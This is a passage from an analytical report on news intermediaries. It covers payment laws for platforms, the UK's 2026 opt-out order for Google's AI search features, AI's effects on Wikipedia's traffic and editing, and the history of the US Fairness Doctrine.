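In 2014 Spain passed a law that made news aggregators pay publishers for showing excerpts. Publishers could not waive the payment, even if they valued the free links. Google News carried no advertising in Spain, and Google closed the Spanish edition that December, shortly before the law took effect. The newspaper association that had campaigned for the levy then asked the authorities to intervene.

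*The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2021) compared the browsing of Spaniards who had used Google News with that of similar people who hadn't. After Google News closed in Spain, its former users read about 20% less news overall and viewed 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites. Small publishers accounted for most of the loss, while large ones saw no significant change. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) also found that smaller outlets suffered most, and estimated that total daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8% to 14%. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since a 10% drop among Google News users should mean a smaller drop among all readers.

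Google News returned to Spain in June 2022, after the country adopted European copyright rules that let each publisher negotiate for itself. Spain's earlier levy had failed because Google could avoid it by closing Google News, which earned little, without changing its search engine.

### Australia's bargaining code

Australia's 2021 code was harder to avoid. Any platform the government designated had to negotiate payment with news businesses. If they couldn't agree, each side would make a final offer and an arbitrator would choose one of the two, which discourages extreme offers. Publishers could also bargain as a group.

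Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week that February. It restored news after the government agreed to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it. Google and Facebook then signed deals with publishers, and the government designated neither company. Rod Sims, who had led the competition regulator that designed the code, put the payments at more than A$200 million a year. The terms were confidential, so outsiders can't check that figure or see how publishers spent the money. Google made a deal with SBS, a public broadcaster, but Facebook refused to.

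The payments depended on the threat of designation, which was weaker against Facebook because Facebook could drop news. In March 2024 its owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals with Australian publishers. That December the government announced a charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by paying publishers. The charge was meant to apply whether or not a platform carried news, so that platforms could not avoid it by blocking news.

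### Meta's news block in Canada

Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. On 1 August Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, measured the effects of the block in *Old News, New Reality* (2024). After a year, Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Other social networks didn't make up for the loss, and total engagement across social media was down 43%. Almost a third of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. Only 22% of Canadians knew about the block. Engagement counts likes, comments and shares, so the engagement figures don't show how many people stopped reading the news, but they show that many outlets lost their main way of reaching people on social media.

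Meta seems to have lost very little. In August 2023, Reuters cited figures from the data company Similarweb showing that the number of Canadians using Facebook each day and the time they spent there had barely changed. The figures covered only the first month, but Meta did not reverse its decision over the next year.

Google stayed and agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, in return for an exemption from bargaining with each publisher. This was less than a third of the roughly C$329 million a year that Parliament's budget office had expected the law to bring in from the platforms. People use search engines to look for news, so removing news would have made Google's main product worse, whereas Facebook could fill the gap with other posts. Publishers had leverage only where the intermediary needed news as a whole.

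### The UK's Publisher Conduct Requirement

A 2024 law lets Britain's competition authority, the CMA, designate a company that has substantial, entrenched market power and a strategically important position in a digital activity. The CMA can then impose rules on the company without first showing that it broke the law. It designated Google in general search in October 2025 and consulted on rules for how Google treats publishers in January 2026. It imposed the final order, which doesn't set a price, on 3 June 2026 and explained its reasoning in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

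The order covers anyone who makes content available on the web, not only news organisations. Google must let publishers stop it from using the pages it collects for search to ground or train its AI products. Training includes fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Both controls apply to AI answers in search and to Google's other AI services, such as the Gemini assistant.

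The CMA originally left out the fine-tuning of search models. Publishers objected that Google could then get around a refusal by fine-tuning a model on their articles instead of retrieving them. Google argued that the same models help rank pages, so leaving out a publisher's work might make Google worse at judging how relevant that work is. The CMA thought Google could limit that risk and added fine-tuning. But Google doesn't have to remove anything its models learned from a publisher's pages before the publisher opted out.

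Another gap is that Google can use pages from a site that has opted out if they appear in an open-source dataset, although it can't pay someone else to collect them. Many publishers opposed this exception because the legal status of some of those datasets is disputed. The CMA replied that such datasets are open to everyone, and that its concern was what Google collects through search.

Publishers asked for several other things that the CMA turned down:

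| Subject | What Google must do | What some publishers also wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Let publishers withhold a whole site, a directory or a single page from grounding in search | Separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode, and for training and grounding |
| Data | Report how often AI features show a publisher's links and how often people click them | Separate figures for each AI feature, and records of what Google's crawler collects and why |
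| Attribution | Take reasonable steps to credit pages clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach them | A minimum standard for prominence, and a process for correcting wrong credits |
| Payment | Nothing so far | Fair terms, including payment |

Google opposed giving publishers separate choices for training and grounding outside search. It argued that this would invite free-riding, because a publisher could accept grounding, which brings visitors, and refuse the training that makes the product possible. The CMA didn't rule on whether that would be unfair. It found no evidence that publishers needed the separation, and it worried that too many options within search would make the controls confusing.

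The CMA dropped a draft attribution test based on whether a page had made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google had warned that it might have to list dozens of sources, and the CMA accepted that identifying the important ones is technically difficult. It also dropped a proposal for Google to publish figures on how factual its answers are, because rivals would not have to do the same. Google must still explain how it measures factuality. Readers therefore get clearer links but no new way to compare how accurate different AI services are.

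The rule on clicks lets publishers test Google's claim that visitors who come from AI answers are more valuable, which they previously had no way to do on their own sites. Google must label visits that come from AI features, so publishers can see for themselves whether those visitors stay, subscribe or leave. The CMA decided against asking Google for a measure of quality because publishers would not trust it.

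### Ranking penalties and foreign publishers

An opt-out would be of little use if Google punished the sites that used it. Before the order, publishers could keep text out of AI Overviews with older tools that limit or block excerpts, but those tools also made their ordinary search results less informative. The order bans Google from using a publisher's choice about opting out as a ranking signal or displaying the publisher's ordinary results differently because of it.

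These protections cover answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. The CMA gave foreign publishers the same choice partly so that British sites that opt out wouldn't lose visitors to foreign rivals that couldn't. It also banned Google from retaliating in other countries, for instance by ranking a site lower there because it had opted out in the UK.

Outsiders will find it hard to check whether Google obeys the ranking rule. Rankings change constantly for other reasons, so a publisher that drops from second place to fifth can't tell why. The CMA can demand internal documents and commission expert reports, but it decided not to require an independent audit at the outset. Google must file compliance reports every six months for the first year, and the CMA expects Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version.

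### The case for a separate crawler

Googlebot, the program that collects pages for Google Search, also collects them for Google's AI answers, so a publisher that blocks it disappears from both. Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler at their own servers without relying on Google to honour a setting.

The CMA agreed that a separate crawler could work about as well as better controls but rejected it as too expensive. A second crawler on Googlebot's scale would visit billions of pages again, and even a small cost to each website would add up. Publishers pointed out that Google already runs several crawlers, and a trade association noted that Microsoft and OpenAI use separate ones. The CMA answered that Google's other crawlers are much smaller, citing figures for May 2025 in which Googlebot made about half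 of all web crawler visits and the others made less than 8%. Microsoft, which competes with Google in search, also called a separate crawler disproportionate.

The disagreement is mostly about how far publishers must trust Google. Separate crawlers would let publishers see which pages Google was collecting for AI, but Google could still pass pages between its systems. The CMA therefore argued that it would have to monitor those systems with or without separate crawlers. Even so, a publisher can confirm from its own records that it has blocked a crawler, but it has to take Google's word for what happens after it changes a setting.

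### What applies now and what Google has released

Most of the order came into force on 3 December 2026, six months after the CMA imposed it. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding in search, because it said this needed more engineering work. The CMA's press release gives nine months for "all changes", but that deadline applies only to the control over individual pages.

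Google had started before the deadline:

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| 3 June | Google begins testing an opt-out switch with some British website owners and showing them how often its AI features link to their pages |
| 17 June | Google starts to act on publishers' choices |
| 31 August | The switch reaches all websites worldwide |
| 1 December | Google begins to show website owners everywhere how many clicks its AI features send them |

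The first date is from Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, and the second is from Southern's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (2026). The third is from Schwartz's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (2026), and the last is from his *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (2026).

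British law required none of this for readers outside the UK. Google released the switch worldwide anyway, which gave publishers elsewhere a choice that their own regulators had not secured. But Google could withdraw that choice in countries without a similar rule.

The switch covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Discover (Google's feed of suggested articles) all at once. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, every site is included unless its owner changes the setting. An owner can choose differently for one section of a site by registering it separately. Excluded pages generally disappear from AI features within a few days. The switch doesn't affect training. For that, publishers need an older control called Google-Extended.

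The click data also has limits. For privacy reasons, Google groups searches into topics instead of showing what people typed. It also combines the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, which publishers had wanted to see separately. Google told the CMA that people move between the two so often that separate figures would be misleading.

### Why opting out alone may change little

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won't Help* argues that an opt-out doesn't address the cause of publishers' losses. When one site opts out, Google still shows an overview above the links. The site doesn't regain the readers who stop at the overview, and it loses the visitors who would have followed its link there, who may go to a competitor that stayed in. Google warns on its help page that content from other sites may still appear and "may appear similar to yours".

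In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 1,000 searches with an overview produced about 380 clicks, and 1,000 similar searches produced about 610 when the researchers hid the overview. Suppose that 30 of the 380 clicks come from links inside the overview, and that ten publishers with equally good pages on a subject share all clicks equally.

| Who opts out | Clicks for each publisher that leaves | Clicks for each publisher that stays |
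|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 38 |
| One publisher | 35 | about 38.3 |
| All ten, so that Google can't write an overview | 61 | – |

All ten would gain by leaving together, but each does better by staying as long as Google can write the overview without that site. The local newspapers that supplied the Associated Press had the same problem. The real loss from leaving could be smaller, since some readers would find the site in the ordinary results, or larger for a site that AI features cite often.

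Several publishers and consumer groups put this argument to the CMA and asked it to start work on payment terms immediately. The CMA replied that it still expected the order to reduce the imbalance in bargaining power. It promised to monitor whether publishers get fair payment and, if necessary, to consider further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value". Its reply doesn't explain why publishers would leave in large enough numbers to worry Google.

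The CMA's better argument is that control over single pages would give publishers of original work some leverage. A newspaper would lose too much by withdrawing everything, but from March it could withhold an investigation or an exclusive interview while leaving its weather reports and recipes available. Google can easily replace a recipe, but only one newspaper may have the interview. That leverage could end once other sites summarise the story and Google uses their summaries instead.

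Opting out may also have drawbacks that the CMA didn't foresee when it made the order. In July Google began placing Top Stories, its row of news headlines, inside some AI Overviews. *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (Southern, 2026) reported that a site that opts out might lose its place there, although Google hasn't confirmed this. If that happens, the CMA will have to decide whether those headlines are an AI feature, which a publisher gives up by opting out, or an ordinary search result, which the order protects.

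Publishers can also give up this choice by contract. Tobitt (2026) reports in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out. The CMA plans to treat deals between Google and publishers as a sign that the order is working, because they may show that Google has more reason to pay. But a deal that removes the right to opt out would also weaken the publisher's position in negotiating a renewal.

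### How many publishers have opted out

Few publishers seem to have used the switch so far, but the early evidence is mostly expectations and individual cases. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* reports that many in the industry expected very few publishers to opt out. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for websites, called the option "nonsensical" and doubted that anyone would use it.

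Lack of click data was one reason publishers waited to test Google's AI opt-out. Until December, Google told publishers how often its AI features showed their links but not how often people clicked them. In *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, Abu-Fadel (2026) names the *Daily Mail* and the technology site Trusted Reviews among those that wanted the click figures first.

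One site that left Google's AI features used its absence to estimate how many clicks they had been sending it. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reports the 21% estimate along with a possible rise in clicks on the site's ordinary listings. If the rise was real, some readers who would have followed a link in an AI answer found the site anyway, and it lost less than 21% of its clicks by leaving. We can't tell from a single site what others would lose, and this site's traffic may have changed for unrelated reasons.

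The new click data will help publishers estimate the risk, but not what they would gain. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, looked at a small, unrepresentative group of sites on the day Google released the figures. AI features brought a noticeable minority of the typical site's clicks from web search. They displayed every site's links more often than before, but on most sites people clicked a smaller share of those links.

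Google says that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. This wasn't true of most of the sites Wilson-Beales checked, though that doesn't disprove Google's figure. The comparison covers only the links that Google showed, so it leaves out people who read an answer and never saw or needed a link. A site could have a higher click-through rate in AI features and still get fewer visitors than before.

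Google's compliance reports should provide better numbers, since they must include data on publishers' use of each control. The CMA also intends to look at which kinds of publisher opt out and what stops the others from doing so.

### Opt-outs in the United States and the European Union

American publishers got their switch when Google released it worldwide. Judge Mehta rejected a publisher opt-out in *United States v. Google* in September 2025. He accepted that AI had created new difficulties for publishers, but none of them had testified, and Radsch recalls that he wrote "there can be no cure without evidence to support it".

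Radsch argues that Agarwal and Sen's experiment now supplies the evidence Mehta lacked. It supplies part of that evidence by showing that overviews take clicks from websites. But the researchers hid the whole overview, while a publisher that opts out removes only its own pages, so the experiment doesn't show that opting out would bring the clicks back. It is stronger evidence for limiting overviews themselves or making Google pay for the pages it uses.

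In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages in AI answers without appropriate compensation, and whether publishers can refuse only by risking their place in search results. Google's worldwide switch addresses refusal but not compensation. The Commission's case was still open in November 2026, when competition authorities in Brazil and India were also examining how Google's AI search affects publishers.

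## Wikipedia: human editors behind machine intermediaries

News publishers want AI companies to pay for their work or stop using it, but Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text for free, even commercially, if they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. Volunteers have written and edited the online encyclopedia since 2001. People still decide what goes into the articles, but search engines and AI systems increasingly control how that information reaches readers.

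### How editors decide what stays

Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article or undo ("revert") someone else's change. According to Information Age's summary of the main rules, articles must be neutral, rely on published third-party sources and contain no original research. Editors who disagree are supposed to argue on the article's talk page. Administrators of the English edition can block people who revert a page more than three times in a day. An elected Arbitration Committee handles the worst disputes, but it judges how editors behaved and leaves the article's text to them.

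Readers can inspect and contest these decisions far more easily than those of a wire editor or a ranking system. Each article has a public edit history, and a reader who objects to a change can join the discussion about it, though few do. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that Wikipedia has 273,000 editors and 1.5 billion monthly readers, or one editor for every 5,500 readers.

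Software has helped edit Wikipedia since 2002, when a bot began turning American census data into short articles about towns. Another bot, Lsjbot, had created a million short articles in several languages by 2013. ClueBot NG has used machine learning to find vandalism since 2010. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that bots are among the most active editors and that some language editions still depend heavily on automatically generated text. But a person must get each bot approved and supervise it. Wikimedia Research's *Research Report N° 13* (2025) warns that language models put pressure on this system, which relies on editors knowing who runs a bot.

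### Human readers and automated traffic

According to the Wikimedia Foundation's plan, nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come through Google, and that traffic is in "structural decline". The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reports that the Foundation aims to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10% by the end of 2026.

Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, wrote the essay *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) with help from an AI model. He calculates that annual page views across the Foundation's projects fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83%. He excluded known bots, but some bots pass as people, so the real decline may be larger. Open Future's *Collective intelligence vs artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an 8% drop in human traffic in 2025.

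Bot activity rose by 50% over the same year, according to Open Future. Bot visits cost more to serve than the same number of human visits. People tend to read the same popular articles, so nearby servers can keep copies ready. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which the main data centres have to supply. In its slides, the Wikimedia Foundation attributes 65% of its most expensive traffic to bots. AI companies can therefore raise Wikipedia's costs while sending it fewer readers.

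### Comparing English articles with other languages

Google introduced AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024, before most other countries got them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost because of the overviews. They compared English articles with the same articles in languages whose readers mostly didn't have overviews yet. If traffic to the English versions fell more than traffic to the others after the launch, overviews could explain the difference.

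The first version of the paper, from February, estimated a loss of about 15% of page views. A revised version estimates a loss of about 5% of visits from search engines. The February model compared the number of views that articles lost, and English articles had far more views to lose. These are the average daily views per article before and after Google began testing overviews in March 2024:

| Edition | Before | After | Views lost | Percentage lost |
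|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | 242 | 17% |
| Japanese | 262 | 239 | 23 | 9% |
| Hindi | 117 | 72 | 45 | 38% |
| Portuguese | 102 | 92 | 10 | 10% |
| Indonesian | 72 | 52 | 19 | 27% |

The average English article lost 242 daily views, and the average article in the other four languages lost about 21. The difference is about 15% of the original English figure. But the other four editions together lost 13.5% of their views, almost as large a share as English. If we compare percentages instead, a rough calculation puts the loss attributable to overviews at only about 3.5%.

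The revised version does compare percentages. It also counts only visits that came directly from search engines, and uses German and French for comparison. Its model is:

expected visits = exp(article effect + month effect + β × overviews)

The article effect accounts for how popular an article normally is in each language, and the month effect accounts for changes that both languages share. The last term applies only to English articles from May 2024 onwards. In the comparison with German, β is −0.0561, and exp(−0.0561) is 0.9455, so English articles got 5.45% fewer search visits than expected. In the comparison with French, they got 4.82% fewer than expected. Each comparison covers at least 499,000 articles. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the total loss at about 100 million visits a month.

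This is an average over all readers of English Wikipedia, many of whom live outside the United States, and over many searches that produced no overview. It is therefore compatible with the much larger drop in clicks that Agarwal and Sen found when people saw one. It also leaves out the further articles these visitors would have opened.

The main weakness is the assumption that English traffic would otherwise have moved in step with German and French. A comparison with Japanese, over a shorter period, gives a loss of 16.53%, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of language. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculated that the result holds if traffic diverged for other reasons by up to 40% of the largest change before the launch for German, and 35% for French, which leaves little room for error. OpenAI also released a better free version of ChatGPT in the same week of May 2024, and English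 speakers may have adopted it faster.

*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure. AI Overviews probably did reduce visits, since the click experiment also suggests a reduction, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

### From fewer visits to fewer editors and donors

Wikipedia carries no advertising, but Henner gives three reasons why it still needs visitors. It raises money by showing them donation banners. Many editors began as readers who noticed a mistake and clicked "edit". Volunteers also want to know that people read what they write.

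The best evidence on editors' motivation comes from a 2011 study by Zhang and Zhu, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite, of China's 2005 block of Wikipedia. Chinese speakers elsewhere could still edit, but their contributions fell by about 43% on average. However, the block removed fellow editors as well as readers, and it was far more drastic than losing 5% of search visits.

It is much less clear that AI has reduced editing. New registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, but much of that period came before ChatGPT, and edits rose by 37%. Henner himself calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant change in the number of English-language editors after ChatGPT's release, and an 8% increase in visitors.

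*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) compared edits to Wikipedia articles with edits to project pages, where editors write policies and organise their work. Immediately after ChatGPT's release, edits to project pages fell by 22% relative to edits to articles, and edits to the project pages' talk pages fell by 25%. But the study found no long-term trend, and more new editors joined discussions on articles' talk pages. The sudden change could also have a cause other than ChatGPT.

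*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) summarises research that found ChatGPT's release sharply reduced the number of questions programmers asked one another on Stack Overflow, and describes the effects on Wikipedia editing as muted. The difference may be that someone who gets an answer from ChatGPT has no reason to post the question, while someone who cares about an article can still improve it.

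The evidence is weakest for the link to donations. The 7.7 million donors in the Foundation's plan are for the financial year ending in June 2024, only weeks after overviews reached all American users, so the figure can't show whether fewer people have donated since.

### Keeping AI text out of articles

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation began testing AI-written summaries of Wikipedia articles. Editors objected immediately, one calling it a "ghastly idea", and the Foundation halted the plan that month. The Foundation owns the servers but depends on volunteer editors, who know this and can organise. Facebook's users had similar leverage in 2017 but didn't plan to use it.

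Editors also had to deal with AI text from outside. Princeton researchers estimated that people had used AI to create about 5% of new English articles in August 2024. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, far longer than a language model takes to write one. In August 2025, English Wikipedia therefore let administrators immediately delete articles with obvious signs that nobody had checked the AI's work, such as invented references or leftover remarks from a chatbot to its user.

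The community went further in March 2026 and banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. The previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that AI-related complaints had been overwhelming editors. Editors may still use AI to suggest improvements to their own writing or to translate articles from other editions, but they must check the result. German Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February with almost two-thirds of the vote, according to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

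Just over 40 editors took part in the English Wikipedia decision, and almost all supported it. That is a small group to set a rule for such a widely read encyclopedia, although other editors could have joined the discussion.

The new rule is hard to enforce. Some people naturally write like a language model, so editors aren't supposed to reject a text for its style alone, and a careful user can probably get AI text through. Autonomous agents are a newer problem. In early March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, said an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Since September 2026, English Wikipedia's editing tool has warned people who paste text containing a major chatbot's hidden data.

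### Charging for access

The Foundation can't charge for text that anyone may copy, so it sells companies fast, reliable access to well-organised data through Wikimedia Enterprise. In January 2026, the service's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller organisations.

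Enterprise brought in $8.3 million in the 2024–25 financial year, up from $3.4 million the year before, according to *Wikipedia Strikes Historic AI Revenue Deals with Tech Giants on 25th Anniversary*. That was about 4% of the Foundation's revenue, so it couldn't replace donations. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation also slows down some scrapers, which gives companies another reason to pay.

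The Wikimedia Foundation is also seeking a legal rule that would require chatbots to credit their sources. In October 2026 it submitted a brief in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026) describes the brief as an attempt at compromise. The Foundation accepts that companies may train models on copied pages. But it argues that a chatbot that fetches a page to answer a question must obey the page's licence, according to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026). For Wikipedia, that would mean crediting the source. In early November the judge had not yet decided whether to accept the brief.

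### Grokipedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia. Grok, the company's AI model, writes its articles. At launch, it had about 885,000 articles, and readers could suggest corrections but couldn't edit the text.

Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared the two encyclopedias soon afterwards. Much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia, though its articles were usually longer. It cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars, which it cited dozens of times. Outside scholars' ratings of the sources also favoured Wikipedia, so the comparison does not depend only on the judgment of editors whom Musk accuses of political bias. xAI may have improved Grokipedia's sourcing since then.

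An AI-written encyclopedia can also influence people who never visit it. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia in several answers during the newspaper's tests. In such cases, one company's model writes the article and another company's model uses it to write an answer, without a human editor having to check either text.

### Whether AI companies need the editors

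AI companies have good reasons to want Wikipedia to continue. Their models need current facts and a large supply of human-written text, because models trained repeatedly on other models' output tend to get worse. The Enterprise deals show that companies will pay something for convenient access to Wikipedia's content.

But editors would find it hard to withhold that text. Neal Reeves, a researcher quoted by King's College London, wants a new arrangement that lets providers such as Wikipedia "retain more power over their material", but Wikipedia's licence is designed to give much of that power away. Google's opt-out for publishers wouldn't help much, because Wikipedia offers its full text as a public dataset, and even the British order lets Google use open datasets.

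Wikipedia's editors could stop work together, which the Associated Press's local contributors never managed to do. In January 2012 they closed English Wikipedia for a day in protest at two American copyright bills, and Congress shelved both within days. A strike against AI companies would put less pressure on them, because they already have copies of the articles and those copies would go out of date only gradually. A shutdown would also immediately hurt Wikipedia's own readers.

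This leverage may already be shrinking. Limy's *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?* reports that Wikipedia's share of the citations in OpenAI's answers fell from 5.32% to 0.29% over the period it tracked. Limy sells services to companies that want to appear in AI answers, and its data come from 977 customer accounts, so they may not reflect the questions people usually look up in an encyclopedia. OpenAI's models can also use what they learned from Wikipedia in training without citing it.

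Because Wikipedia bans original research, its facts should all be available elsewhere, and an AI system can read many of the same sources. It would be harder for a model to replace the public arguments in which editors decide which sources to trust and how to describe a dispute. AI companies will need the editors' work as long as their models do it noticeably worse and their customers care about the difference. Even after that, human editors and AI systems would still need someone to report the news.

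## Which countermeasures worked, and why

Publishers, regulators, users and some companies have tried to limit intermediaries' control over selection, with mixed results. The table groups 16 attempts by method. Saying an attempt "worked" means only that the people it was meant to help regained some control.

| Type | Countermeasure | Who should regain control | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
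| Forced access | Order opening AP to competitors, 1945 | Rejected newspapers | AP admitted papers it had kept out | Worked |
| Forced access | US Fairness Doctrine, 1949–1987 | Listeners and viewers | Some groups won airtime, but the effect on debate is disputed | Worked in part, then repealed |
| Forced access | Google search data for rivals, 2025 | Rival search engines | Appeals continue | Too early to tell |
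| Changed defaults | Android choice screen in Russia, 2017 | Phone users | Yandex rose from roughly 40% of searches to about half | Worked |
| Changed defaults | EU choice screens, 2024 | Phone users | Google's share fell by less than 2% | Failed |
| Opt-outs | EU right to delisting, 2014 | People named in search results | Google removed almost half the requested links | Worked, within narrow limits |
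| Opt-outs | UK order on AI answers, 2026 | Publishers | Few seem to have opted out so far | Too early to tell |
| Payment | German law, tested by Axel Springer in 2014 | Publishers | Springer lost traffic and gave in | Failed |
| Payment | Spanish levy, 2014 | Publishers | Google News closed and news sites lost visits | Failed |
| Payment | Australian code, 2021 | Publishers | Google and Meta paid, but Meta refused to renew | Worked in part |
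| Payment | Canadian law, 2023 | Publishers | Google pays, but Meta blocked news | Worked in part |
| User-chosen ranking | Chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X | Users | Feeds changed, but political attitudes did not detectably change | Worked in part |
| User-chosen ranking | Dutch order on Meta's feeds, 2025 | Users | Meta now remembers the user's choice | Worked so far, under appeal |
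| User-chosen ranking | Bluesky's custom feeds | Users | Little evidence yet on how they affect users | Too early to tell |
| Human review | Community Notes, from 2021 | Users | Notes reduce sharing, but most never appear and AI now writes over half of those that do | Worked in part |
| Human review | Wikipedia editors' resistance to AI text, 2025–26 | Editors | They stopped AI summaries, but their ban on AI text is hard to enforce | Worked in part |

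Each of the four successes gave one group control over something specific, such as AP membership or the search results for a person's own name. None gave the public a say in how editors or ranking systems choose. The Fairness Doctrine was more ambitious because it set rules, on the audience's behalf, for what kind of material broadcasters selected.

### What the Fairness Doctrine required

American broadcasters need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must consider the public interest when it grants or renews one. In 1941 the FCC told stations not to promote their owners' opinions. It lifted that ban in 1949 and gave stations two duties instead, which became known as the Fairness Doctrine:

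- They had to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance.
- They had to include contrasting views on those issues.

*The Strange Life and Death of the Fairness Doctrine* (Pickard, 2018) finds that most reformers of the time wanted to keep the ban on broadcasters' editorials and saw the Fairness Doctrine as a consolation prize.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*, the doctrine required stations to decide which opposing views mattered and who could best present them, and to give those speakers free airtime if nobody would pay. It didn't require equal time for everyone who asked. A later rule gave stations a week to notify anyone personally attacked during a discussion of a public issue, send them a script or tape, and offer them a chance to reply. Penalties ranged from an order to provide airtime to the loss of the licence.

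In 1969 the Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*. A Pennsylvania radio station had refused to let the writer Fred Cook answer an attack on him. The court reasoned that radio frequencies are scarce, so the government may require broadcasters to share them, and it put "the right of the viewers and listeners" above that of the broadcasters. Newspaper readers had won no such right in the AP case.

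Many kinds of campaigners used the fairness doctrine. From 1967, stations that ran cigarette advertisements had to give opponents of smoking free airtime. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative who campaigned against the Equal Rights Amendment, relied on the doctrine to get coverage.

Presidents also used the Fairness Doctrine. *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020), which argues against similar rules for the internet, describes how the Kennedy White House secretly organised a committee to demand airtime from stations that criticised its nuclear test ban treaty. In 1964 Democrats used complaints to obtain about 1,700 free broadcasts in the last weeks of the election campaign. Richard Nixon's aides later found that threatening television networks with regulation often made them more cooperative.

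### Whether it widened or chilled debate

The FCC concluded in 1985 that the fairness doctrine discouraged the debate it was supposed to promote. Listeners often complained about one-sided programmes but rarely about subjects a station had never covered, so a station could avoid trouble by airing as little controversy as possible. One station in Southern California had already spent money preparing a series on religious cults, but dropped it because it feared the cost of a complaint.

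Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, tested this with data on radio formats. News, talk and public affairs rose from about 7% of AM radio formats in 1987, the year the FCC repealed the Fairness Doctrine, to almost 28% in 1995. Earlier deregulation in 1981 had made little difference.

The timing supports the FCC, but the doctrine also applied to FM radio, where these formats had reached only 7.4% by 1995. AM stations had other reasons to change. FM's better sound had drawn music listeners away, and satellites had made it cheap to broadcast a talk show nationwide. Hazlett and Sosa argue that repeal let AM stations exploit their advantage in talk. But a station's format doesn't show whether its programmes included opposing views.

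Evidence from television suggests the opposite. According to a Los Angeles Times column (1989), a study of 217 stations found that time spent on public affairs programmes about current issues fell by 51% between early 1979 and early 1988. The study was by Essential Information, a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and the FCC disputed its finding. The study can't show that repeal caused the fall, because the second period began less than five months after repeal and the FCC had already dropped other programming rules for television in 1984.

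A survey described in the same column is better evidence on whether the doctrine led stations to air both sides. The FCC had kept some of the doctrine's duties for ballot measures, but many stations didn't know this. Of those that knew, 98% agreed to air opposing views on these measures, compared with only 56% of those that thought the whole doctrine was gone. Stations that kept up with the law may have been more conscientious anyway, and it is easy to promise something in a survey, but the gap is large. The doctrine may well have reduced the amount of political talk on AM radio while making stations more willing to air both sides.

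### Repeal and the growth of talk radio

In 1986 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never made the Fairness Doctrine binding law, which left the FCC free to drop it. Congress passed a bill to save it in 1987, with support from many conservatives, but President Reagan vetoed the bill and the FCC repealed the doctrine that August. Another attempt failed in 1991 after a veto threat. Supporters tried again after Bill Clinton's election in 1992, but by then conservative talk radio had a large audience and its hosts campaigned against the effort. The FCC removed the last references to the doctrine from its rules in 2011.

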